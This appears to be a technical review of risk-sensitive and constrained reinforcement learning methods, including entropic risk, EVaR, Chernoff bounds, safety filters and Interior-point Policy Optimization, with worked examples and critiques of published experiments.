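V(s) is the entropic cost from state s onward, and ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The twisted environment is the adversary's model from the dual formula, which makes costly outcomes more likely. The twisted policy makes the agent more likely to choose costly actions. At β = 0.05, a robot that takes the shortcut half the time takes it 99.9% of the time under the twisted policy.

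These distributions come from differentiating the recursion. V(s) is a logarithm of an average over actions, so its derivative has one term for the change in the policy and another for the change in Q, averaged under π*. Q in turn contains a logarithm of an average over next states, and its derivative is the average of ∇V(s′) under p*. Repeating these steps to the end of the episode gives the stochastic theorem:

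∇ρ = (1/β) Σₛ w*(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s; θ) exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here w*(s) is the expected number of visits to s in the twisted process. For continuous states and actions, integrals replace the sums. In the robot's case, the exponential factor is 2.00 for the shortcut and 0.003 for the steady route, and the gradient is 39.9. With exact values, the exponential factor cannot exceed 1/π(a | s; θ). But a learned critic is inexact, and at β = 0.05 an error of 100 in Q − V multiplies the factor by 148.

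The deterministic theorem removes that exponential. It applies to policies that map each state to a single continuous action μ(s), such as a set of motor torques. Then V(s) equals Q(s, μ(s)), with no average over actions and therefore no logarithm to differentiate at that point:

∇ρ = Σₛ w*(s) ∇μ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a), evaluated at a = μ(s)

The actor needs only the slope of Q with respect to the action. The visit weights w*(s) still depend on the twisted environment, which the agent cannot sample, so rsEAC replaces them with the frequency of each state in a buffer of past experience. It also leaves out a second term that is hard to estimate from old data. Granados and Pacheco prove that a small enough step along this approximate gradient doesn't worsen the entropic cost of any state, provided the policy has separate parameters for each state, which a neural network doesn't. With the replaced weights,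 states leading to disasters also receive no extra weight in the actor's update, so all of the risk aversion has to come from the critic.

### Stabilising the critic

In rsEAC, the critic network outputs a logarithm. Write x for its output at (s, a), which approximates βQ(s, a), and y for the target, the sum of βc and the output at the next state. Training still minimises (eˣ − eʸ)², because a squared error between the logarithms would bring back the bias. Up to a constant, the gradient of this loss is eˣ(eˣ − eʸ)∇x. Factoring out the larger exponential gives:

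eˣ(eˣ − eʸ) = exp(m) f(x, y), where m = x + max(x, y)

The factor f always lies between −1 and 1, so only exp(m) can overflow or vanish. For a risk-averse agent, Granados and Pacheco subtract the smallest m in the training batch from every m and clip the result at 5. The largest exp(m) in a batch is then at most e⁵, or about 148, times the smallest. With these changes, training produced optimal policies in all four CartPole settings.

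The clip affects exactly the transitions that make the objective risk-averse. For the rare-disaster policy at β = 0.05, in batches whose smallest m is zero because they include a final step with no remaining cost, the clipped updates from ordinary episodes and disasters would balance when the critic's estimate is about 26. The correct value is 150. The agent would still be risk-averse, but much less than it should be at this β.

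rsEAC builds on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic one. Since the critics output β times the cost, a risk-averse agent must take the larger output. The paper's equation for the target does this, but its pseudocode always takes the smaller, which is correct only for risk-seeking agents.

The algorithm also multiplies the next state's output by a discount factor γ for stability, although the gradient theorems concern undiscounted episodes. At the optimum of the squared loss, before clipping, the critic then satisfies:

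Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βγQ(s′, a′))]

This is the nested objective with βγ in place of β, so the discounted algorithm doesn't optimise the entropic risk of the whole episode.

### What the experiments show

The simplest test used a table of values, with no neural network. An agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid beside a cliff, with a penalty of 1 per move and 10 for a fall, and each move had a 20% chance of going to a random neighbouring square. After 50,000 episodes, the agent with β = 1 took a long route away from the cliff, and a risk-seeking agent walked along the edge. At β = 10 the values exploded and the agent could not reach the goal. The instability therefore comes from the exponential recursion itself, though neural networks may make it worse.

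Granados and Pacheco then tested rsEAC on three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each robot earned reward for speed in either direction, and part of the track added zero-mean noise to the reward, with a standard deviation of 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant. Each algorithm trained for 1 million steps with 10 random seeds. They compared rsEAC with three baselines. R-AC is an earlier actor-critic for entropic risk, MVPI penalises the variance of per-step rewards, and the third is a policy-gradient method that penalises Gini deviation, another measure of spread.

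rsEAC spent little time in the noisy regions and earned higher returns than R-AC on all three robots. It roughly matched MVPI on Swimmer and HalfCheetah and beat it on Ant. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final values. The comparison with R-AC also involves some tuning, because the candidate values of β were 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05 for rsEAC but 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1 for R-AC.

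We can learn little from these tasks about how the method handles rare disasters. For normally distributed noise, the entropic penalty is exactly β/2 times the variance, so a noisy step on Swimmer carries a penalty of between 0.125 and 2.5, depending on β. A variance penalty gives the agent the same incentive, which may explain why MVPI did about as well. The robots could also avoid the noise by moving the other way, with no loss of reward. A harder test would include a rare large loss and a faster route that risks it. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their techniques may not stabilise training in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task.

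### Reweighting surprises

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Mihatsch and Neuneier objected that exponential utility offered no obvious route to a model-free algorithm, one that learns without estimating transition probabilities. Their method instead changes how strongly the agent reacts to unexpected outcomes, without transforming the total cost.

The surprise at each step is the temporal-difference error δ = c + γV(s′) − V(s), the amount by which the outcome was worse than expected. Ordinary learning moves V(s) in proportion to δ. The reweighted version, stated here for costs, first multiplies δ by 1 + κ if it is positive and by 1 − κ if it is negative. For a risk-averse agent, κ lies between 0 and 1, so bad surprises count for more than good ones.

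For a single random cost, V settles at the value where the weighted surprises cancel. With κ = 0.9, the rare-disaster policy's ordinary episodes have a total weight of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and its disasters have the same total weight, 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, so the policy scores 110, midway between 10 and 210. The borderline policy scores 25.4 and the steady policy 20. No update is more than twice its ordinary size. Doubling every cost doubles the scores, whereas the entropic measure would require a new β.

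With this method, what the agent optimises no longer has a simple description. Over several steps, the result depends on when bad news arrives as well as on the distribution of the total cost, because only the entropic measure has the tower property. Reweighting also does not help an agent that has not yet experienced a disaster, since its estimate still drifts towards 10.

### Q-learning with a convergence proof

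The objection about algorithms has since lost some of its force. Q-learning is a model-free method that keeps a table of values for every state and action and updates one entry after each transition. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, present what they describe as the first such algorithms for discounted exponential utility. They start from a recursion that Porteus studied in 1975, which for costs reads:

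x(s, a) = exp(βc(s, a)) × E[ (minimum over a′ of x(s′, a′))^γ ]

Applying the right-hand side to two tables shrinks the largest gap between their logarithms to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates from any positive starting table therefore converge to the same solution.

One of their algorithms moves x(s, a) slightly towards the value of the right-hand side for one sampled next state. The other works with logarithms, which are easier to keep within range, and avoids the bias by maintaining a separate running average of the exponential. That average changes faster than the main table, so it is nearly up to date whenever the algorithm takes its logarithm. Thoppe and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge, under conditions on the step sizes and on how the agent explores. They also prove that the second algorithm's error after n updates shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n when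 it can sample state-action pairs independently.

The paper's worked example has a safe action with no reward and a risky action that earns a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state that costs 10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the trap's discounted cost is 100. A risk-neutral agent takes the risky action because its value is 0.917, compared with 0.826 for taking the safe action once and then returning to the risky one. At a risk parameter of 0.1, the exponential recursion assigns the risky action a cost of 47.6 and the safe action a cost of zero.

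Thoppe and colleagues also equate the solution of the recursion with the expected exponential of the discounted total. This is generally false when randomness remains after the first transition, which is also why the nested and whole-episode values of a delayed disaster differed in planning. If the rare-disaster cost arrives two steps from now and the agent doesn't learn it until then, the expected exponential is 248 with β = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, but the recursion gives 334. By Jensen's inequality, any such error is an overestimate. The algorithms therefore learn the best policy for a nested objective, and the proofs do not show that this policy is best for the exponential of the discounted total.

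### Which exponential factors are unavoidable

A rate such as 1/√n hides constants that may depend on β. Sample-complexity bounds make that dependence explicit by counting how much data an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study agents that learn by running complete episodes. In the worst environment, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, any algorithm needs a number of episodes of at least the order of:

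(SAH / ε²) × exp(|β|G)

G is the largest total reward an episode can yield, and the expression holds for small ε. For a risk-averse agent, the hard case is a loss of about G with a probability near exp(−|β|G). Multiplying the penalty exp(|β|G) by that probability gives a number near 1, so the loss matters to the objective. But the agent must run about exp(|β|G) episodes to see it once. At β = 0.05, a loss of 200 would be this hard to learn about if its probability were about 1 in 22,000. The disaster in the rare-disaster policy has a probability of 1 in 20, so it is far easier to learn about.

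Earlier algorithms for this problem had guarantees containing exp(2|β|H), which can be the square of the necessary factor or more. Essakine and Vernade trace the excess to loose error estimates and give an algorithm whose guarantee contains only exp(|β|G). If |β|G is 10, this reduces the factor from about 485 million to 22,000.

The same correction holds for the nested objective with discounting, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces the episode length and rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Mortensen and Talebi had proved that an agent with access to a simulator needs at least on the order of exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) samples, but their method's guarantee had twice that exponent. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed the method and removed the factor of two. The upper and lower bounds now differ only by a power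 of 1/(1 − γ).

*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), by the same three researchers, proves upper and lower bounds on how much data an agent needs when it learns from a fixed dataset. Both bounds again contain exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) when ε is small. The agent also needs more data when the dataset seldom includes the states and actions that the best policy would visit.

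For any algorithm, there are environments where the amount of data needed grows exponentially with |β| times the range of possible totals. How much this matters in practice depends on that product. With γ = 0.99, the exponential factor is 2.7 at β = 0.01, 148 at β = 0.05 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A designer who raises β to guard against rarer disasters should expect to need more data.

### The claim of faster convergence

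Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient* that risk aversion can make learning faster. They study REINFORCE, the basic likelihood-ratio algorithm, with an exponential objective. It brings the expected size of the gradient down to at most ε within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², the same order as ordinary REINFORCE. They also claim that the risk-averse version needs fewer iterations for suitable values of β. The analysis assumes that the gradient of the expected return changes smoothly with the policy's parameters. It also assumes a limit on the average squared size of the gradient estimates, which may rise with the gap between the policy's objective value and the best one, and with the size of the true gradient.

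On CartPole, they compared risk-averse agents at β = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 with a risk-neutral one over 2,000 episodes and 10 runs. The agent with β = 0.01 learned more steadily, and the one with β = 0.1 learned faster and reached higher returns. They report similar gains in a grid world and a robot-navigation task.

This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, which concern finding a nearly optimal policy in the hardest environment. A point with a small gradient may be far from optimal, especially since an exponential objective can be nearly flat. CartPole's discounted return can reach about 87 in 200 steps. At that return, with β = 0.1, one more unit changes the objective by only about 0.0002, so a fixed ε is a much weaker requirement than for the ordinary return.

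The printed gradient also weights each action by the exponential of later rewards only, so it is not the gradient of the stated objective. Earlier rewards can be dropped from the gradient of an average, but in an exponential they multiply everything that follows, so omitting them gives each visited state the wrong weight.

CartPole also has no random disasters, because its dynamics are deterministic once an episode begins. The agent more likely learns faster because a risk-averse exponential gives most of its weight to episodes in which the pole falls early, which are the ones an untrained agent needs to correct. This helps training, but it is not evidence that the agent can learn about a danger it has rarely encountered.

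## Bounding the chance of violation with exponentials: an inventory problem

The planning and learning methods above leave the choice of β to the designer, who may care about something easier to state, such as the chance that an episode exceeds the cost limit. The exponential objective gives an upper bound on that chance, and finding the tightest bound also determines β.

### The Chernoff bound

For any β > 0, exp(β(C − d)) is at least 1 when C ≥ d and positive otherwise, so it is never smaller than the violation count. Averaging over episodes gives the Chernoff bound:

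P(C ≥ d) ≤ exp(−βd) E[exp(βC)] = exp(β(ρ_β(C) − d))

The inequality holds for every positive β, so the designer can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. For the borderline policy with d = 25, the right-hand side is 0.5 exp(−11β) + 0.5 exp(β). Its derivative is zero when exp(12β) = 11, or β ≈ 0.20. The same method applies to the other two policies.

| Policy | Best β | Chernoff bound | True violation probability |
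|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | as large as possible | 0 | 0 |
| Rare-disaster | 0.0022 | 0.994 | 0.05 |
| Borderline | 0.20 | 0.666 | 0.5 |

The bound is nearly useless for the rare-disaster policy and ranks it below the borderline policy, even though the borderline policy violates the limit ten times as often. For the rare-disaster policy, the right-hand side is 0.95 exp(−15β) + 0.05 exp(185β). The second term, which comes from the disaster, reaches 1 by itself at β = 0.016. β therefore has to be much smaller than that, and the first term is then still close to 0.95. Even Markov's inequality, which divides the average cost by the limit, gives a tighter bound of 0.8.

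The exponential bound is loose partly because the exponential is convex. Any convex increasing penalty that never falls below the violation count must lie above a function of the form max(C − η, 0)/(d − η), with η < d. The best choice of η gives bounds of 0.667 for the rare-disaster policy and 0.545 for the borderline policy. These still rank the policies in the wrong order, and only a non-convex function such as a sigmoid can correct that.

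The exponential bound does better when the total is a sum of many small independent costs. Suppose each of 1,000 steps costs 1 with probability 0.02, so the average is again 20. The chance of reaching a total of 40 is about 0.00004 and the bound is 0.00036, which is about eight times too high but still small enough to be useful. A low bound proves that violations are rare, but a few very high-cost episodes can make the bound high even when violations are rare.

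### The optimality front

Marthe and colleagues use the bound to choose policies. They work with rewards and count an episode as a failure when its return is at or below a threshold T. Setting C = −return and d = −T turns this into the problem of keeping the cost C below the limit d. The cost can then be negative, which the Chernoff bound allows.

The aim is to minimise the bound over both β and the policy. The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter, so the exponential recursion can find the best policy for each β, and a search over β can then find the lowest bound.

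The obvious way to choose β is to try values on a grid. With 10 steps, step costs between −1 and 1, and a limit of zero, the grid spacing must be about 0.002 to get within 1% of the best bound. Covering β from 0 to 5 then takes about 2,500 runs of the recursion, most of which return a policy that an earlier run already found.

The best policy changes only at isolated values of β. For a fixed policy with finitely many possible total costs, E[exp(βC)] is a finite sum of exponentials in β. Two different sums of this kind can be equal at only finitely many values of β, so the best policy has finitely many breakpoints and stays the same between them. Marthe and colleagues call the resulting set of policies, with their ranges of β, the optimality front. They show that in a problem with randomly drawn rewards and transitions, the best policy almost surely changes at each breakpoint by one action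 in one state at one time step.

The earlier example with the lift and the stairs has two breakpoints. The robot's first action changes at β ≈ 0.012 and its choice at the junction at β ≈ 0.022, so the front consists of three policies.

Once the front is known, the bound is no longer needed, because the user can compute each policy's true violation probability and choose the policy with the lowest probability. The user can reuse the same front for any other limit, or for CVaR at any level, without further planning.

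However, the user can choose only from policies on the front, which may not include the one with the lowest violation probability. Suppose the delivery robot could follow only the rare-disaster policy or the borderline policy. The borderline policy has the lower exponential penalty at every positive β, so apart from a tie at β = 0 it is the only policy on the front. The user would get a violation probability of 0.5, although the rare-disaster policy has a violation probability of 0.05.

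### Jumping between breakpoints

To find the front without a fine grid, the algorithm calculates how far it can raise β before the best action could possibly change. Take one state, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the entropic costs of its best and second-best actions at the current β. Raising β by ε multiplies each exp(βC) by exp(εC), which lies between exp(ε c_min) and exp(ε c_max), where c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest possible costs. At worst, the best action gets the largest factor and its rival the smallest. The best action still wins if βρ₁ + ε c_max < βρ₂ + ε c_min, which rearranges to:

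ε < β (ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (c_max − c_min)

The algorithm can jump by this amount without missing anything. At β = 0 the formula gives a jump of zero, so the first jump uses Hoeffding's lemma instead, which allows a jump of 8 times the gap in average cost divided by the squared range of costs.

At the junction, the stairs cost 8 on average, the ramp costs 10, and the range is 44 − 4 = 40. The first jump is 8 × 2 / 40² = 0.01, nearly halfway to the breakpoint at 0.022. The gap in entropic cost is then 1.2, so the next jump is 0.0003. Jumps shrink further as the two actions' entropic costs approach each other. When a jump would be smaller than a preset minimum, the algorithm moves by that minimum until the best action changes. It can therefore miss a policy that is best only over a narrow interval of β.

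For a problem with several steps, the algorithm works backwards. At the last step, it divides the range of β into intervals for each state. Within each interval, all later actions are fixed. At the step before, the algorithm searches each interval for new breakpoints. It also stores the distribution of remaining cost for every interval, which makes the final comparison of true violation probabilities easy.

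Marthe and colleagues test the search on one choice between two actions. Expressed as costs, the first action costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second costs 2 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The second is better until β reaches log 49, about 3.9. The jumping method evaluated 22 values of β to locate this point to within 0.01 on the range from 0 to 8, while a plain grid would need 800. On random problems with 8 actions, the jumping method needed up to about 35 times fewer evaluations than the grid.

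The amount of computation the method needs depends on the number of breakpoints. The proven upper bound on this number grows exponentially with the numbers of states and steps, but the observed counts were far lower. In random problems with one state, raising the number of actions from 5 to 50 increased the average number of breakpoints only from 1.25 to 2.36.

### The inventory experiment

The main test problem models a shop that can store 10 units of a product and trades for 10 periods, starting with no stock. In each period it decides how many units to order. An order costs 3 plus 2 per unit, storage costs 1 per unit, and each sale brings in 4. Demand is random and averages 5 units. The shop fails if its total profit is at or below a threshold, which is a chosen fraction of the best achievable average profit. The cost C is minus the total profit, and d is minus the threshold.

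Marthe and colleagues compared the best of the 20 policies on the optimality front with the policy that minimises the Chernoff bound, the policy with the highest average profit, and a nested method that reapplies the threshold criterion at every step. They also calculated the true optimum, using a state that includes the profit so far. The table gives each policy's actual failure probability, including for the policy chosen by the bound.

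| Method | Threshold: 1/4 of best average | 1/3 of best average | 1/2 of best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the front | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.26 × 10⁻³ |
| Chernoff bound alone | 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.28 × 10⁻³ |
| Highest average profit | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.24 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.73 × 10⁻³ |
| Nested threshold | 1.54 × 10⁻³ | 8.37 × 10⁻³ | 1 |
| True optimum | 6.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.85 × 10⁻⁴ |

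At the lowest threshold, the best policy on the front fails about once in 79,000 runs, compared with once in 9,000 for the policy that maximises average profit. Picking from the front by true failure probability nearly halves the failure rate obtained by using the bound alone, but this advantage almost disappears at the highest threshold. The nested method does worse than ignoring risk, and at the highest threshold its policy always fails.

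The true optimum fails once in 1.6 million runs, one-twentieth as often as the best policy on the front. Policies on the front choose an order using only the current stock and the period number. Two shops can reach the ninth period with the same stock when one has already made enough profit and the other is slightly short. The first should avoid spending money on stock it may not sell, while the second may need to order enough for one more good period. A policy that ignores past profit has to place the same order for both. The gap in failure rates narrows as failure becomes more common, to a factor of about 4 at half the best average and 2 at three quarters.

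Marthe and colleagues attribute the gap to this missing information and state that no policy without it could come close to the optimum. But their results don't include the best policy without this information, so some of the gap may arise because the front omits good policies, as it omitted the rare-disaster policy.

A second experiment supports their explanation. An agent has 15 steps to cross a grid beside a cliff. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal and penalised only for falling, so there is no accumulated cost to track before either event. Here the front contained a policy that matched the true optimum. Its chance of falling was 3.72%, compared with 4.50% for the risk-neutral policy.

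The inventory problem is small enough to solve exactly, so a designer would have little reason to use the front. The method is meant for problems where costs take so many values that a table of accumulated costs becomes too large. But the algorithm stores distributions of remaining cost, which also grow with the number of possible values. Marthe and colleagues suggest approximating these distributions when they become too big. The method also assumes known transition probabilities, and extending it to an agent that has to learn them is an open problem.

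### Entropic value at risk

A designer may instead fix an acceptable violation probability α and ask which cost limit the bound can guarantee. Setting the Chernoff bound equal to α and solving for d gives ρ_β(C) + (1/β) log(1/α). The lowest such value is the entropic value at risk, or EVaR, which Ahmadi-Javid presented as a new risk measure in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012):

EVaR_α(C) = min over β > 0 of { ρ_β(C) + (1/β) log(1/α) }

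(If the lowest value is approached only as β grows without bound, EVaR is that limiting value.) A policy with EVaR_α(C) ≤ d violates the limit d with probability at most α. The designer chooses α, the bound on that probability, and the minimization determines β. Doubling every cost doubles EVaR, so comparisons no longer depend on the choice of units, as they did with a fixed β.

EVaR is never lower than CVaR at the same level. A comparison of what an imaginary adversary may do shows why. For CVaR, the adversary can change the probability model from P to Q as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely. Every such change has a relative entropy KL(Q‖P) of at most log(1/α). For EVaR, as *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, the adversary can use any model with a relative entropy of at most log(1/α). It therefore has all the options it had under CVaR and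 some others. The full order is:

average ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR ≤ highest possible cost

For the worst 5% of episodes, CVaR and EVaR are equal for each of the three example policies, at 20, 210 and 26. For the worst 10%, the rare-disaster policy has a CVaR of 110, because half of those episodes cost 210 and half cost 10, but its EVaR is about 187. For a normally distributed cost and α = 0.05, CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations above the average and EVaR is 2.45. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* describes a solution that meets an EVaR limit as a conservative certificate for CVaR. With a limit of 150 on the worst 10%, for example, the rare-disaster policy would be acceptable under CVaR but not under EVaR.

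EVaR is easier to minimise than CVaR. Minimising it over policies again means running the exponential recursion for different values of β, so the best policy needs no record of past costs, whereas the best policy for CVaR generally does. In the inventory problem, the policy chosen by EVaR also had a good CVaR. Its average profit in the worst 5% of runs was 32.3, compared with 32.5 for the best policy on the front and 31.5 for the policy that maximises average profit.

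Like the entropic measure, EVaR can't account for outcomes that the model gives zero probability. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls this EVaR's blind spot and proposes a counterpart based on Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability has to move between outcomes, so the adversary can put probability on outcomes that the model rules out.

### Filtering unsafe actions

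The exponential bound can also be used to check single actions while an agent is running. In *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) train one policy to earn reward and a backup policy only to stay safe. A filter replaces the first policy's action when it looks too risky. In psychology, "inhibitory control" means the ability to suppress a habitual response.

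Let V(x) be the expected discounted cost from state x when the agent follows the backup policy. Every unsafe state has an immediate cost above some minimum, so V is at least that high there. The designer can therefore choose a boundary b such that every state with V(x) ≤ b is safe. The next state x⁺ is random, both because of noise and because the agent has only a probability distribution over possible dynamics. The filter requires ρ_β(V(x⁺)) ≤ ξ for some ξ below b. The Chernoff argument, applied to V(x⁺) in place of an episode's cost, gives:

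P(V(x⁺) > b) ≤ exp(β(ρ_β(V(x⁺)) − b)) ≤ exp(−β(b − ξ))

Among the actions that meet the requirement, the filter picks the one closest to what the reward-seeking policy wanted to do.

The guarantee covers one step and weakens over a long run. If β(b − ξ) = 5, the chance of leaving the set V ≤ b is at most 0.0067 per step, but over 100 steps the guaranteed probability of staying inside is only 51%. Raising it to 95% requires β(b − ξ) to be about 7.6. A larger β tightens the bound but also raises ρ_β(V(x⁺)), and beyond some point no action meets the requirement. Lederer and colleagues prove that a small enough β works if the backup policy always brings the average of V(x⁺) below a level that is less than b.

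Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on the simulated HalfCheetah robot. The robot's body mass was uncertain, and its speed limit conflicted with its reward for speed. A larger β or a lower ξ reduced the number of violations and the reward. The software enforced the requirement only as a penalty, so the proven guarantee did not strictly apply. At the most permissive settings, the filtered robot exceeded the speed limit about as often as the unfiltered one but earned much less reward. The researchers take the lower reward as a sign that it exceeded the limit by less. The test was small, with 100 time steps and three random seeds per setting.

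*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) extends the filter to groups of agents that choose their actions independently. Each agent looks for an action that meets the requirement even if the others act as badly as possible. If no such action exists, the agent stays close to a policy already known to be safe.

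## A logarithmic barrier on average cost: Interior-point Policy Optimization

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) keeps the ordinary limit on average cost, E[C] ≤ d, and changes only how training enforces it, whereas entropic objectives and EVaR change the quantity that the agent keeps low. IPO adds to the objective a term that falls without bound as the average cost approaches the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) took the idea from interior-point methods, which are optimisation algorithms that approach the boundary of a constraint from the permitted side.

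### The objective

IPO builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. For each action in a batch of experience, let r be the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. Let A be the action's advantage, an estimate of how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average action in the same state. PPO maximises:

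L = E[ min( rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A ) ]

The clip function forces r into the range from 0.8 to 1.2 (a common setting), and taking the minimum removes any benefit from moving the policy further than that in one update. IPO maximises:

L + (1/t) log(d − E[C])

The difference d − E[C] is the slack, and t is a positive number that the designer chooses. With several cost limits, the objective has one logarithmic term for each.

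Liu and colleagues knew of no earlier interior-point method for reinforcement learning with constraints. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zeng and Zhang, 2018) had already added a logarithmic barrier to PPO, but that barrier limits how far each update moves the policy and does not involve a safety cost.

### The implied cost weight

The gradient of the barrier term with respect to the policy's parameters is:

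∇ (1/t) log(d − E[C]) = −∇E[C] / (t × slack)

A Lagrange multiplier λ would contribute −λ∇E[C]. The barrier therefore acts as a cost weight of 1/(t × slack), which rises automatically as the slack shrinks. With d = 25, the weights are:

| Average cost | Slack | Weight, t = 20 | Weight, t = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 24.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 24.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 |

The barrier's weight depends only on the current slack, whereas a Lagrange multiplier depends on the history of violations, so it can lag behind the policy.

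Training settles where the weight equals the reward that one more unit of average cost would bring. If that reward is 0.1 and t = 20, the policy settles at a slack of 0.5 and earns 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 less reward than a policy exactly at the limit. If one more unit of cost brings only 0.01, the slack is 5 and the loss is again 0.05. The loss is always 1/t as long as reward rises in proportion to cost.

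Liu and colleagues state a general version of this result, in which the gap from the constrained optimum is at most m/t for m constraints. In their proof, they find a policy where the gradient is zero and conclude that it is the best policy for the implied cost weights. That step is valid for a convex problem, but a neural-network policy with zero gradient may be only a local optimum. For deep reinforcement learning, the bound is best used as a guide to choosing t.

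The units of cost do not affect the gradient, because doubling every cost and the limit only adds a constant to the objective. If every reward doubles, however, t must halve to keep the same balance between the reward and the barrier.

### The three example policies

IPO treats the three example policies alike because they have the same average cost. With t = 20, each one gets a barrier term of (1/20) log 5 = 0.08 and a cost weight of 0.01.

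A designer can separate them by putting a shaped cost inside the logarithm, as in (1/t) log(b − E[h(C)]) for some bound b. With h(c) = c² and b = 625, this enforces the earlier limit of 25 on the certainty equivalent, which excludes only the rare-disaster policy. Liu and colleagues define a constraint broadly enough to allow any function of an episode's costs, but they test only discounted sums and per-step averages.

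### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with two other constrained methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) solves an approximate constrained problem at every update and needs second derivatives. Primal-Dual Optimization (PDO) adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, and in these tests it used the same clipped objective as IPO. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

In Point-Gather, an agent collects 2 apples in a field with 8 bombs and may collect at most 0.1 bombs on average. Point-Circle rewards running around a circle but adds cost when the agent leaves a narrower safe region, with a limit of 5. HalfCheetah-Safe rewards a simulated two-legged robot for running under a speed restriction, with a limit of 50. On all three tasks, IPO reached a higher reward than CPO at a lower cost, although CPO learned faster. PDO matched IPO on Point-Gather but fluctuated more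 during training. It did worst of all on Point-Circle, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a bad starting value and learning rate for the multiplier.

With the Point-Gather limit loosened to 1, CPO's policy collected about 1 bomb per episode and IPO's about 0.25, with almost the same reward. The bomb counts differ because IPO's implied cost weight is small when there is plenty of slack but never reaches zero, so IPO keeps removing any cost that brings no reward.

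A larger t increased both reward and cost, so a designer can find a suitable value by bisection, lowering t when the cost exceeds the limit and raising it when the cost is well below it. PDO has two settings to tune, and its results changed noticeably with both.

### Results as a baseline in 2026

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested IPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Their own method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, adds a correction to the usual Lagrange multiplier whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. Let g = E[C] − d be the excess. To a first approximation, the smallest change in the policy's parameters that removes the excess has length g/‖∇g‖, where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the gradient. CSPO adds half the square of this distance, multiplied by a constant α between 0 and 1, to the quantity that training minimises. During a violation,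 the total weight on cost is then:

λ + αg/‖∇g‖²

With an excess of 2 and α = 0.3, the correction adds 2.4 to the weight where the gradient has length 0.5, but only 0.0375 where it has length 4. The correction therefore shrinks as cost becomes more sensitive to the policy's parameters, where a large push might overshoot. It is zero below the limit, so it does not change the solutions of the original constrained problem.

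The table gives average reward and cost over the last 100 rounds of training, for five seeds. Each figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Task | IPO reward | IPO cost | CSPO reward | CSPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,124 | 26.6 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,270 | 30.4 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,826 | 23.8 | 2,008 | 15.5 |
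| Hopper | 186 | 27.1 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 25.6 | 91 | 4.8 |
| CarButton | 1.13 | 34.7 | 0.70 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.9 | 28.6 | 10.2 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 23.4 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

IPO finished above the cost limit on eight of the nine tasks, which a logarithmic barrier should in theory prevent. On six of those eight, the whole 95% confidence interval for its cost lies above 25. IPO earned more reward than CSPO only on CarButton and CarGoal, and it exceeded the limit on both.

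The comparison somewhat favours CSPO because Belouadah and colleagues set α separately for the locomotion and navigation tasks but list a single penalty factor for IPO. Liu and colleagues recommend searching for t on each task. Better tuning might well have reduced IPO's violations, but poor tuning is less likely to explain its cost of 34.7 on CarButton, where it evidently trained for a long time while violating the constraint.

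### Unsafe starts, steep gradients and noisy slack

The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so IPO needs a starting policy that already satisfies the limit, and an untrained network often doesn't. In Point-Gather, a randomly initialised policy had a cost of about 0.8, while the limit in the main experiment was 0.1. The published algorithm has no step for this case. A program that computes the weight directly as 1/(t × slack) will run without an error, but the weight becomes negative and the update pushes the cost up.

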